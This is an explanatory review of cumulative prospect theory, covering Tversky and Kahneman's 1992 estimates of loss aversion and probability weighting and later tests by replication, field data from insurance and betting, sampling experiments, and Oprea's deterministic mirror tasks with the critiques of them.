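Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students, about half of them women, at Berkeley and Stanford. None had specialised in decision theory. Each attended three one-hour sessions, several days apart, and received a flat $25. The main set of problems had 28 prospects with gains and 28 with losses, each with two outcomes and stated probabilities.

A computer displayed a prospect, such as a 25 per cent chance of 150 dollars and a 75 per cent chance of 50, together with its expected value and seven sure amounts between the two prizes. The student chose between the prospect and each sure amount. A second set of seven, spaced more closely around the point where the student had switched, narrowed the range. Tversky and Kahneman took the midpoint between the lowest sum accepted and the highest rejected as the certainty equivalent. The median certainty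 equivalent for the example above was 72.50 dollars, against an expected value of 75. Students never had to price a gamble directly, and the program rejected inconsistent answers, such as accepting less than an amount the student had already refused.

Eight more problems measured loss aversion. In four of them, students accepted or refused even-odds bets as the possible win varied. The median win that made a bet acceptable was $61 for a possible loss of $25, $101 for $50, $202 for $100, and $280 for $150, or about twice the loss.

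The remaining problems show that the doubling is specific to losses. Starting from an even chance of losing 50 dollars or winning 150, students would accept a loss of 125 only if the win rose to 301. Tversky and Kahneman then added 150 dollars to all the fixed amounts, so the starting point was an even chance of winning 100 or 300, and the smaller prize fell to 25. This time students accepted the change when the larger prize rose to 401. They required 151 dollars more to accept a 75-dollar increase in a loss, but only 101 dollars more to accept a 75-dollar reduction in a gain. A rank-dependent theory without a reference point cannot explain so large a difference.

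Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formulas to each student separately. The median exponent $\alpha$ was 0.88, the median $\lambda$ was 2.25, and the median $\gamma$ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For chances of 5, 50 and 95 per cent of winning 100 dollars, these medians imply certainty equivalents of about 10, 37 and 77 dollars. The students' median answers were 14, 36 and 78.

The loss-aversion estimate, $\lambda = 2.25$, fits less well. The published median parameters imply that a student facing an even chance of losing 100 dollars would demand a possible win of about 274 dollars, because $\lambda$ is above 2, an even chance weighs slightly more for losses than for gains, and value rises less than proportionally with money. The students' median demand was 202 dollars, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 1.7. Medians taken one parameter at a time need not describe any single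 person, although Tversky and Kahneman report that a fit to the median answers gave nearly the same parameters. Later pooled estimates of $\lambda$ are also lower, so 2.25 is a doubtful constant to borrow. Tversky and Kahneman relied more on the qualitative pattern than on their estimates, which depended on the formulas they had assumed.

Participants received a flat payment, so they might have chosen differently with real money at stake. To address this, Tversky and Kahneman cited an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata, in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at those stakes, the students' average selling price for a 5 per cent chance of a prize was three times the gamble's expected value. But they showed little risk aversion at higher probabilities, which Tversky and Kahneman attributed to the method, since people asked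 for a selling price tend to name more than they would accept in a choice.

### From the curve to decision weights

| Stated probability | Weight, gains (γ = 0.61) | Weight, losses (γ = 0.69) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

For a gamble that pays either a single prize or nothing, the table gives the prize's decision weight directly. A 1 per cent chance of the prize has a weight more than five times its probability, and a 99 per cent chance has a weight 8 percentage points below its probability. The rows for 1 and 99 per cent are less reliable than the others, because Tversky and Kahneman found that their formula was a reasonably good approximation for probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent.

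When a prospect has more than one prize, the weight on each prize depends on its rank as well as its probability. For example, a prospect might pay 100 dollars with probability 0.05, 50 dollars with probability 0.45, and otherwise nothing. The 100 dollars gets a weight of $w(0.05)$, or 0.13. The 50 dollars gets $w(0.50)-w(0.05)$, which is 0.42 − 0.13 = 0.29, well below its probability of 0.45. The remaining weight of 0.58 goes to the zero outcome. The CPT value is 0.13 × 100^0.88 + 0.29 × 50^0.88, or about 16.6, and the certainty equivalent is about 24 dollars, compared with an expected value of 27.50.

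Moving the 5 per cent chance to a different outcome changes its weight a great deal:

| Chance of 100 | Chance of 50 | Chance of nothing | Weight of the 5% outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 50% | 0.13 |
| 45% | 5% | 50% | 0.025 |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.21 |

In the middle row, the improbable outcome's weight is only half its probability. Cumulative prospect theory therefore predicts that people overweight an improbable outcome when it is the best or worst of a set of gains, but usually underweight an equally improbable one in between.

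The same table shows why a decision weight cannot be a belief. If it were, someone would have to believe that a 5 per cent chance was really 13, 2.5 or 21 per cent, depending on the prize attached to it. But the students in the experiment could read the exact probability on the screen. Wakker notes that Edwards proposed the term "decision weight" in 1954 because the transformed numbers, unlike probabilities, need not add up to one.

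A mistaken belief about the odds can add to the effect of the weighting. If someone mistakes a 1 per cent chance of a prize for 3 per cent, the fitted curve gives the prize a weight of 0.10. Correcting the belief would lower the weight to 0.055, still well above the true probability of 0.01.

A game from the 1992 paper combines gains and losses. You roll a die, win the number of dollars shown if it is even, and pay that number if it is odd. Every outcome has probability 0.167, but with the median estimates the weights differ:

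| Outcome in dollars | +6 | +4 | +2 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision weight | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The biggest win and the biggest loss receive more than half of the total weight, which is 0.87. Weights have to add up to 1 only when all outcomes lie on the same side of the reference point. The expected value of the game is a gain of 50 cents. Mainly because of $\lambda$, its CPT value is about −1.4, as unattractive as a certain loss of 60 cents.

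### The fourfold pattern

Applied to gambles with a single prize or a single loss, the theory predicts four attitudes to risk. The students' median certainty equivalents for 100 dollars show all of them:

| | Winning 100 dollars | Losing 100 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance | Worth 14; expected value 5. Risk-seeking | As bad as losing 8; expected loss 5. Risk-averse |
| 95% chance | Worth 78; expected value 95. Risk-averse | As bad as losing 84; expected loss 95. Risk-seeking |

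When the chance of a gain or loss was 10 per cent or less, the students were risk-seeking in 78 per cent of choices about gains and risk-averse in 80 per cent of choices about losses. When it was 50 per cent or more, they were risk-averse in 88 per cent of choices about gains and risk-seeking in 87 per cent of choices about losses. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern.

At high probabilities, the weighting function and the concave value function both lower the certainty equivalent. A 95 per cent chance of 100 dollars has a weight of only 0.79, and the value function reduces its certainty equivalent slightly further. At low probabilities, the weighting function raises the certainty equivalent while the value function lowers it, so risk-seeking depends on which effect is stronger and does not directly measure overweighting. Near zero, Tversky and Kahneman's $w(p)$ is close to $p^{0.61}$,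 so with a value-function exponent of 0.88 the certainty equivalent of a small chance of $x$ is roughly $p^{0.69}x$, which exceeds the expected value $px$. With an exponent of 0.5, it would be about $p^{1.22}x$, which is less than $px$, so the same weighting curve would be consistent with a dislike of lottery tickets.

### Prelec's curve, and Gonzalez and Wu's

Tversky and Kahneman chose their weighting formula because it was simple and fitted the data. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived another from conditions on preferences:

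$$w(p)=\exp\big(-(-\ln p)^{a}\big),\qquad 0<a<1$$

Prelec's main condition concerns gambles that a person must win several times in a row. Suppose you find $10,000 for certain exactly as good as a one-in-two chance of $30,000, and a one-in-two chance of $10,000 exactly as good as a one-in-six chance of $30,000. (Expected utility would require one in four instead of one in six.) Now suppose you must win twice in a row, so one half becomes one quarter and one sixth becomes one thirty-sixth. Prelec assumes that if the smaller prize is adjusted so that getting it for certain is as good as a one-in-four chance of $30,000, then a one-in-four chance of the adjusted prize is as good as a one-in-36 chance of $30,000.

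The parameter $a$ controls how strongly the person distorts probabilities. When $a = 1$ there is no distortion, and as $a$ approaches 0 the curve becomes a flat step between impossibility and certainty. For any $a$, the curve crosses the diagonal at $1/e$, about 0.37, where its slope equals $a$. Estimates from several data sets put the crossing close to that point, including 0.34 for gains and 0.38 for losses in the 1992 experiment.

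Those figures depend on the formulas used to fit them. In *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function*, Wu and Gonzalez (1996) tested the curve's shape without assuming a value function. They gave people series of choices that differed only in a consequence shared by both options, so that a change in preference revealed a change in the slope of $w$. The curve was concave below a probability of about 0.40 and convex above it.

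Prelec plotted his curve with $a$ = 0.65 against Tversky and Kahneman's, and the two are hard to tell apart over most of the range. At a probability of 1 per cent, they give weights of 0.067 and 0.055. At one in a million, Prelec's formula gives 0.004 and the 1992 formula about 0.0002, roughly one-eighteenth as much. The 1992 experiment included no probability below 1 per cent, so its data cannot be used to choose between the formulas in that range. Prelec's weights also respond less to proportional changes in probability near zero, where doubling the probability from one to two in a million multiplies the weight by only 1.2. His curve produces the fourfold pattern with any power value function, but if the value function is strongly curved, it predicts risk-seeking for gains only at very small probabilities. With an exponent of 0.5, the probability must be below about one in 1,400.

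A single parameter cannot separate a person who is insensitive to differences in probability from one who simply likes gambling. Richard Gonzalez and George Wu, who estimated curves for individual people in 1999, used two:

$$w(p)=\frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

Here $\gamma$ controls curvature, which they interpret as how well the person discriminates between probabilities, and $\delta$ controls elevation, which they interpret as how attractive the person finds gambling. A person with $\gamma$ = 0.6 and $\delta$ = 0.6 gives an even chance a weight of 0.38, and their curve crosses the diagonal at a probability of 0.22. For someone with the same $\gamma$ but $\delta$ = 1.4, the weight is 0.58 and the crossing is at 0.70, so this person overweights most probabilities. Prelec also gives a two-parameter version of his formula, $\exp(-b(-\ln p)^a)$, in which raising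 $b$ lowers the curve. Such parameters measure the two traits only approximately, and *Measuring Probabilistic Risk Attitudes* proposes formal measures of attractiveness and discriminability for any weighting function.

Students in the 1992 experiment differed widely, which the median curve does not show. For small chances of a gain, the share of risk-seeking choices ranged from 16 per cent in one student to 100 per cent in more than half. For small chances of a loss, it ranged from 0 to 80 per cent. Some of this variation was noise, as the correlation between answers to the same problem in different sessions averaged only 0.55. Caution about one kind of gamble also did not carry over to another, and students who were more risk-averse about likely gains were, if anything, slightly more risk-seeking about likely losses.

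### Do the weights depend on rank?

Tversky and Kahneman fitted the 1992 weighting curve only to prospects with two outcomes, either both gains or both losses, counting zero as either. The 1979 and 1992 formulas give the same weights for such prospects, so the experiment did not test whether an outcome's rank affects its weight. They expected rank-dependent weighting to be inaccurate in detail.

Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested directly whether an outcome's weight depends on its rank. One of their gambles pays 24 dollars with probability 0.3, 18 dollars with probability 0.3, and a third amount with probability 0.4. They measured how far the 18 dollars could fall, if the 24 rose to 29, to leave the gamble exactly as attractive as before. This reduction measures the weight of the 24 dollars relative to that of the 18. When the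 third amount drops from above 24 dollars to between 18 and 24, the 24 becomes the best outcome. By the fitted curve, its weight should rise from 0.16 to 0.32 while that of the 18 dollars stays the same, so people should accept almost twice the reduction. On average they accepted 4.34 dollars before the change in rank and 4.32 after it.

Bernheim and Sprenger ruled out a nearly straight weighting function as the explanation for that result. When they changed the probabilities and kept the ranks fixed, the weights were as nonlinear as in earlier studies. Further tests also counted against the 1979 theory, which predicts violations of dominance that did not appear. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people also dislike complexity in a gamble, which would make a gamble less attractive when one of its prizes is split into several.

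In *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020) replied that the procedure had captured heuristics instead of preferences. For example, people might have ignored the third amount because both options contained it. In *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022) therefore added questions in which the third amount differed by a dollar between the options, so that they no longer had an amount in common to ignore. They also trained participants in the probabilities, cut the number of decisions and tried stakes up to sixteen times as high, though the highest were hypothetical. Across seven conditions with almost 700 people, changes in rank altered the average answer by 3 per cent or less. In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, Wakker (2023) still disputed both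 the results and their novelty.

The 2022 experiment answers the cancellation objection well, and a predicted doubling would be easy to detect. But these tests compared weights across ranks only for outcomes with a 30 per cent chance. They did not compare a rare prize at the top of a gamble with an equally rare one in the middle, the contrast that led Quiggin to rank dependence.

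## Replications, market data and rare events learned from experience

Kahneman and Tversky inferred distorted weights from the answers of groups of at most 141 people. In the summer of 2019, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues put 17 of their 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries (*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, 2020).

### The 1979 problems, forty years on

The survey ran online in 13 languages. The money was again hypothetical, and the researchers scaled the amounts to local incomes, so 3,000 Israeli pounds became about 6,000 dollars in the United States. They left out the problems about holidays and the half-price insurance policy, and every participant answered all the others.

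When the countries were pooled, 15 of the 16 majority preferences that had been statistically significant in 1979 appeared again. The exception was the choice between a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of 3,000, where 51 per cent preferred the chance of 4,000, compared with 65 per cent in 1979. Within single countries, 247 of 304 results replicated. Most of the effects (77 per cent) were smaller than the originals, and Ruggeri and colleagues acknowledge that the small samples of 1979 may have exaggerated the original effects.

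Kahneman and Tversky based their argument on pairs of problems, such as the two choices in the Allais paradox. Ruggeri and colleagues tested 13 pairs. Ten showed the expected contrast in every country, and the three that did not all concerned the reflection effect, the reversal of preferences between gains and losses.

The evidence for overweighting small probabilities is less uniform than those figures suggest. Ruggeri and colleagues tested it with pairs of problems in which one problem offers a choice between a 45 and a 90 per cent chance, and the other a choice between a 0.1 and a 0.2 per cent chance. These pairs replicated well, except that the reversal between gains and losses at the tiny chances did not replicate in a few countries. But they show only that doubling a tiny chance matters less than doubling a moderate one, which could be true even if people underweighted both tiny chances.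 Kahneman and Tversky derived $w(0.001)>0.001$ from two other problems, which resemble buying a lottery ticket and buying insurance. Both majority preferences held in the pooled data, but the contrast between them was significant in only 63 per cent of countries, and it was not significant among the quarter of participants recruited through a paid online platform. Ruggeri and colleagues also report that a smaller replication by Millroth and colleagues, in which most participants had low numeracy, found no significant preference for the 0.1 per cent chance of winning.

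A majority pattern can also hide large differences between people. Prospect theory could account for 91 per cent of the paired choices in the 19 countries, but that figure includes choices that expected utility also predicts. Only 47 per cent fitted prospect theory alone, and the most common number of such pairs per person was five. A commentary published on Springer Nature Communities argues that a descriptive theory should explain these individual differences and that prospect theory does not. Repeating the problems also does not show what causes the answers, since the economist Ryan Oprea later found similar patterns in tasks that involved no risk.

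### How much more do losses count?

The replication provides no estimate of λ, the coefficient of loss aversion, because the 1979 problems never mix a gain with a loss. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. The mean was 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 is above that range. Few features of a study's design were closely related to the size of its estimate.

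Other pooled estimates are lower still. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares Brown and colleagues' estimate of 1.955 with two of them. Neumann and Böckenholt obtained 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, from 33 studies of consumers' brand choices. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart obtained 1.31 from 17 studies of gambles with a possible gain and a possible loss. The difference matters to anyone reusing one of these estimates. If value is linear in money and an even chance has the same weight for gains and losses, someone with a λ of 1.955 needs a possible win of about $196 to accept an even chance of losing $100. With a λ of 1.31, $131 would be enough.

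Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that social scientists still believe in a general loss aversion despite evidence against it, and that the relative impact of losses and gains depends on the context. Gal's doubts began with a classic experiment in which people who own a mug value it more than people who do not. He repeated it in 2003 and got the usual result, but he told Undark (*Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion*, 2021) that most of his participants did not seem to care much about the mugs. He suspected that owners kept their mugs, and the others kept their money, out of inertia.

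Inertia could also explain why people refuse even bets, since refusing usually means doing nothing. It explains less well why Tversky and Kahneman's students demanded about 50% more to accept a larger loss than to accept an equal reduction in a gain, since in both cases they were deciding whether to accept a change. In their reply to Gal and Rucker, outlined on the blog beoutlines (2019), Simonson and Kivetz concede that loss aversion is less universal and less firmly established than most people think. But they still regard people's reluctance to take very favourable bets with a possible loss as strong evidence for it.

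Researchers also disagree about the role of the size of the stakes. In *The case against loss aversion*, Collins mentions Eldad Yechiam's analysis of the 1979 paper's assumption of loss aversion. Yechiam is one of several researchers who conclude that people often treat gains and losses alike. Defenders reply that loss aversion appears even for small sums.

The choice of participants may matter more. Three surveys with real money at stake covered 3,000 people in representative US samples. About half the participants were willing to accept gambles with a possible loss and a negative expected value. Earlier studies, mostly of students and other laboratory volunteers, had found that 70 to 90 per cent of people were loss averse. In the surveys, loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, so university samples may overstate it. A population can therefore have an average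 λ of nearly 2 even if a large minority, or even half, of its members are not loss averse.

### Insurance deductibles

Hypothetical choices do not show whether distorted weights matter when people spend their own money. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, studied 4,170 American households that bought car and home insurance from one company. Each household chose three deductibles, the amounts it must pay itself on a claim, for collisions, other damage to the car and the home. The researchers used the company's records to predict each household's chance of a claim within a year, which averaged 7 per cent for collisions, 2 per cent for other damage to the car and 8 per cent for the home.

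A household that pays a lot for a low deductible might have a strongly concave utility function, or it might overweight the chance of a claim. Researchers cannot separate these explanations using a choice between only two deductibles, but they can with a menu of three or more. Suppose a household has a 5 per cent chance of a claim and would pay at most 50 dollars more in premium to lower its deductible from 1,000 dollars to 500. If its utility is linear, it must be treating the 5 per cent chance as 10 per cent, because 0.10 × 500 = 50. A household that weights the chance correctly would also pay 50 dollars if its utility were concave enough.

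The two households differ on the next step, from 500 to 250 dollars. The one with linear utility would pay another 25 dollars, half what it would pay for the first step, because the reduction is half as large. The one with concave utility would pay only 18.61 dollars, because concavity makes the last dollars of a large loss hurt the most, and the first step has already removed them. Barseghyan and colleagues could not observe the most each household would pay, so they estimated the two effects from how choices varied with premiums and claim probabilities, without assuming a formula for the weights.

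| Chance of a claim | Estimated weight | Weight on the 1992 curve for losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The households' weights are close to those from the laboratory, but they rise more slowly with probability. Between 2 and 10 per cent, they rise slightly less than the probability does, while the 1992 curve rises about a third more than the probability. Barseghyan and colleagues found that their estimates looked more like the curve Kahneman and Tversky drew in 1979, which did not run smoothly down to zero, but Barseghyan's team had little data on probabilities below 1 per cent.

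For the household in the example, lowering the deductible from 1,000 to 500 dollars saves 25 dollars on average. The household would pay about 35 dollars for this with the estimated curvature of utility alone, about 56 with the estimated weights alone, and about 75 with both. When the researchers excluded distorted weights from the model, they needed a coefficient of risk aversion twenty times as large to fit the choices.

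Loss aversion measured from current wealth cannot explain the pattern, since every outcome of an insurance choice is then a loss. In a later theory, by Kőszegi and Rabin, people measure losses from what they expected, so a claim hurts more because it might not have happened. This has the same effect as replacing the claim probability $\mu$ with

$$\mu+\Lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

where $\Lambda$ is the strength of this kind of loss aversion. To turn 2 per cent into the estimated 8.3 per cent, $\Lambda$ has to be about 3.2. That value would turn 10 per cent into 39 per cent, far above the estimated 16. Loss aversion of this kind may contribute, but it cannot account for the weights alone.

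The study cannot show whether households knew their odds. A family that believes its 5 per cent chance of a claim is 11 per cent makes the same choice as one that knows the chance and gives it a decision weight of 0.11. A policy of telling people the true odds would help the first family and perhaps do nothing for the second. Earlier field evidence was mixed. Barseghyan and colleagues cite studies of telephone-wire insurance and British horse-racing bets that found little sign of probability weighting.

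### Long shots

In racing, researchers can check what bettors pay against how often horses win at given odds. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, used records of all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Betting on horses at 100/1 or longer lost 61 per cent of the money staked. Betting at random lost 23 per cent, and backing the favourite in every race lost 5.5 per cent.

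Bettors may overpay for long shots because they enjoy risk, which a convex utility function would represent, or because they give small chances too much weight. Snowberg and Wolfers show that either a suitable utility function with accurate probabilities or a suitable weighting function with linear utility can perfectly fit the prices of simple bets on the winner. To distinguish between these explanations, they fitted each model to the simple bets and used it to predict the prices of more complicated ones.

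An exacta is a bet on which horse will come first and which second. Suppose one horse is at 4/1, which pays a profit of 4 dollars for each dollar staked, and another is at 9/1. In the weighting model, these odds imply weights of 1/5 and 1/10 on each horse winning. If the 4/1 horse wins, the weight on the 9/1 horse coming second is 1/10 divided by the remaining 4/5, or 1/8. The exacta therefore has a weight of 1/5 × 1/8 = 1/40, which corresponds to odds of 39/1. The same calculation for the opposite order gives 44/1. In the data, the average odds for such pairs were 39/1 and 44/1.

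The model of risk-loving bettors instead treats an exacta like any other bet with the same long odds, so it predicts that bettors will accept a much worse return. Snowberg and Wolfers compared the two models on exactas, quinellas (the first two horses in either order) and trifectas (the first three in order):

| Bet | Number of bets | Average error, weighting | Average error, love of risk | Weighting model closer |
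|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 28% | 34% | 58% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 36% | 39% | 54% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 57% | 100% | 71% |

The weighting model does better in each comparison, but its errors are large. Its success depends on the assumption that bettors weight each stage of the bet separately, first the winner and then the runner-up. If they applied the weighting function to the overall chance of the exacta, both models would predict the same prices. Like the insurance data, betting prices cannot distinguish a decision weight from a mistaken belief about a horse's chances.

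The distortion is also much milder at the racetrack than in the laboratory. Prelec's curve fits the simple bets with a parameter of 0.928, where 1 means no distortion. A 1 per cent chance then gets a weight of about 0.016, compared with 0.067 at the value of 0.65 that Prelec used. A machine-learning objective that used the racetrack curve would therefore overweight rare outcomes far less than one that used the laboratory curve.

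Kahneman and Tversky had also cited reports that bettors favour long shots in the last race of the day, when most of them are losing and want to break even. Snowberg and Wolfers found no statistically significant change in that race.

### Learning the odds by sampling

In the 1979 and 1992 experiments, people read the probabilities. Outside the laboratory, they often have only their own experience to judge from. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two situations with 100 students in Haifa. Half read descriptions of the gambles, and the other half saw two unlabelled buttons. Each click drew one outcome from the gamble behind that button. Students could click as often as they liked at no cost before choosing a button for a draw that counted, at two cents a point. In each group, 25 students answered each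 problem.

| First option | Second option | Chose first, described (%) | Chose first, sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | 36 | 88 |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64 | 44 |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48 | 20 |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64 | 12 |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Certain loss of 3 | 36 | 72 |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Certain loss of 3 | 72 | 44 |

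Every difference is in the direction expected if people who sampled gave the rarer outcome less weight than people who read about it, and all but the one in the second row are statistically significant. In the top row, the rare outcome is the 20 per cent chance of getting nothing, which put off most readers but few samplers. The samplers chose as if they underweighted rare events, whereas in prospect theory people overweight them.

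One cause is that they drew very little. The median was 15 clicks per problem, about seven on each button. The chance that seven draws never produce an outcome with a probability of 10 per cent is

$$(1-0.1)^7=0.9^7\approx 0.48$$

so almost half the people who draw seven times would never learn that the prize of 32 exists. In the experiment, 18 of the 25 people who sampled that gamble never saw it, more than the 12 this calculation predicts, though some drew fewer than seven times and a group of 25 leaves room for luck. For someone who has seen only zeros, taking the certain 3 requires no distortion of probability at all.

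Larger samples reduce this problem but don't remove it. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times, an outcome with a 10 per cent chance should appear twice on average. About 392 people will see it less often than that, 285 exactly twice and 323 more often. The average frequency across all of them is still correct. What people saw also affected their choices. Across the problems with a rare gain, 23 per cent chose the option containing it when it had appeared less often than expected, compared with 58 per cent when it had appeared at least as often as expected.

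Hertwig and colleagues also found signs that people gave more weight to recent draws. The average payoffs in the second half of each person's draws predicted 75 per cent of choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so this extra weight on recent draws would reduce its influence even on someone who had seen it.

### How much of the gap is sampling error?

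Barron and Ursino (2013) report in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that Fox and Hadar (2006) attributed the gap to sampling error, since small samples contain too few rare events. On that view, prospect theory might still hold if applied to the frequencies people had actually seen.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, analyzed 80 data sets covering some 45,000 choices from experience and 31,000 from description. People who learned about the options by sampling chose those with an attractive rare outcome less often than people who read descriptions, and chose those with an unattractive rare outcome more often. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points. When one option was certain, the gap was about 20 points and widened as the event became rarer. It almost disappeared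 when both options were risky. In those problems both options often contain an improbable prize, so underweighting one prize can offset underweighting the other.

Participants in later studies sampled about as little as Hertwig's. When people decided for themselves when to stop, they took a median of 20 draws, and in 36 per cent of cases they missed at least one possible outcome. After such incomplete samples, they chose the option with the better average in the draws they had seen 89 per cent of the time. Wulff and colleagues conclude that small samples are the largest cause of the gap.

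Sampling errors do not seem to be the only cause of the gap between choices from description and choices from experience. Some experimenters gave one group a description of the exact frequencies that members of another group had sampled, and the gap was 4.8 points in one such study and 10 in another. This method can make the gap look too small. If a person never saw the prize of 32, for example, the matching description offers a choice between a certain 0 and a certain 3, which everyone answers the same way. Other experimenters made people work through a fixed set of draws that contained each outcome in its true proportion. The gap was then 18.7 and 22.7 points, as large as usual, but these participants were not allowed to choose when to stop. The estimate of how much of the gap sampling error explains therefore depends on the method used to remove that error.

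Wulff and colleagues avoided both interventions by searching their data for people who happened to see frequencies within a tenth of the true probabilities. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough such cases. They also found signs that people weight probabilities differently after sampling, but only when one of the options was certain. Ten of 21 studies found that recent draws counted for more, nine did not, and two found that early draws counted for more.

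A more recent experiment, in the supplement to *Is There a Description-Experience Gap in Choices*, found a smaller difference. Choices were consistent with overweighting rare events 48 per cent of the time when people read descriptions of both options and 43 per cent of the time when they sampled both.

Experience can also outweigh a description that people have already read. When offered a choice between a sure loss of 1 and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20, most people at first take the sure loss, as the fourfold pattern predicts. If they repeat the choice and see the result each time, the majority switches to the gamble in fewer than five rounds.

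## The same errors in tasks without risk

People who swap a sure loss for a gamble after a few rounds of feedback may have first chosen the sure loss by mistake, not because they preferred safety. Ordinary gambles cannot be used to tell which, because no valuation of a gamble is plainly wrong. Someone who values a 90 per cent chance of 25 dollars at 20 dollars may simply dislike risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, removed the risk but kept the rest of the task, so that each question had a right answer.

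### A lottery and its mirror

Oprea described every gamble as 100 boxes of money. In one of them, 90 boxes hold 25 dollars each and 10 are empty. If the computer opens one box at random and pays what is inside, the boxes are a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of 25 dollars. The "deterministic mirror" of that lottery has the same boxes and a different rule. The computer opens all of them, adds up the contents and divides by 100:

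$$\frac{90\times 25+10\times 0}{100}=22.50$$

A mirror therefore pays the expected value of its lottery with certainty. Participants chose between the boxes and a sure amount that rose a dollar at a time, and the amount at which they switched was taken as their valuation. Someone who dislikes risk could reasonably switch at about 20 dollars in the lottery, but doing so in the mirror means taking 20 dollars instead of a certain 22.50, which no attitude to risk can justify.

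In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and the 12 mirrors, in random order. Their valuations of both showed the usual fourfold pattern. Averaged over the eight relevant tasks, the pattern was 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. The median difference between a person's valuations of a lottery and its mirror was zero in every task.

Two of the tasks measured loss aversion. In one, half the boxes cost the participant 10 dollars and the other half pay $X$, and the participant shows how large $X$ must be for them to prefer the boxes to getting nothing. The mirror pays $(X-10)/2$, so anyone who refuses it when $X$ is 14 turns down a certain 2 dollars. Many people refused such offers. The lotteries implied a λ of between 1.5 and nearly 2, and loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong in the mirrors.

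People who made larger errors in mirrors also tended to deviate further from expected value in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation was 0.62 when deviations against the fourfold pattern or loss aversion counted as negative. A theory based purely on tastes for risk would predict that people show the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea classified only 14 per cent of participants this way, and another 59 per cent as showing the pattern at least as strongly in mirrors as in lotteries.

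Oprea concludes that the weighting curve largely reflects how hard it is to combine several amounts and frequencies into one value. People fall back on rough methods, and their errors have the shape of the curve. He suspects that they avoid the effort of setting the problem up properly. Arithmetic does not seem to be the obstacle, since the results hardly changed when he used four boxes instead of 100 and, in some tasks, prizes of 20 dollars. In his view, people may still have tastes for risk, but such valuations do not reveal them reliably. Asking participants to type in a price, instead of choosing from a list, changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

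Oprea also ran the experiment with 113 university students, who had more training and five times the incentives. The fourfold pattern was weaker in both kinds of task, and it was 82 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Loss aversion was only 54 per cent as strong in mirrors, so a real dislike of losses could explain more of it.

### Did participants understand the boxes?

In *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, Wu (2025) announced a critique written with Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and Robert Walatka, which they revised in July 2025. They found that 75 per cent of participants made at least one error in the comprehension questions, which concerned 50 boxes with 16 dollars and 50 empty ones. The lottery gives a 50 per cent chance of receiving 16 dollars, while the mirror gives no chance of this because it always pays 8. Among the 25 per cent who made no errors, the median valuations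 of mirrors largely matched expected value, while those of lotteries followed prospect theory.

Some participants also gave valuations that make no sense under either rule. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn reports that 21 per cent of participants valued 10 boxes of 25 dollars above 90, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier experiments. Even among those who made no comprehension errors, the figure was 12.4 per cent. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* (Sohn, 2025) puts the figure for the mirrors at 55 per cent and finds that the remaining participants valued them much closer to expected value.

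Careless answers matter because they can produce the fourfold pattern unaided. Suppose a fifth of participants answer at random between 0 and 25 dollars, so that they average 12.50, and everyone else gives the expected value. The mean valuation of a 10 per cent chance of 25 dollars is then

$$0.8\times 2.50+0.2\times 12.50=4.50$$

and the same sum for a 90 per cent chance gives 20.50. Divided by the prize, these are weights of 0.18 and 0.82. The first is almost exactly what the 1992 curve gives, though nobody in the example distorts a probability. Careless people would also be careless about both kinds of task, which would create a correlation between them.

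The medians in this example stay at 2.50 and 22.50, so the choice of average became a large part of the dispute. Oprea (2025) showed in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the mean valuations of mirrors still deviate in the direction of prospect theory among people who made no errors. The correlation between mirrors and lotteries also remains about as strong in this group. He called the median a "knife's edge" statistic because a small change in the answers could move it off expected value.

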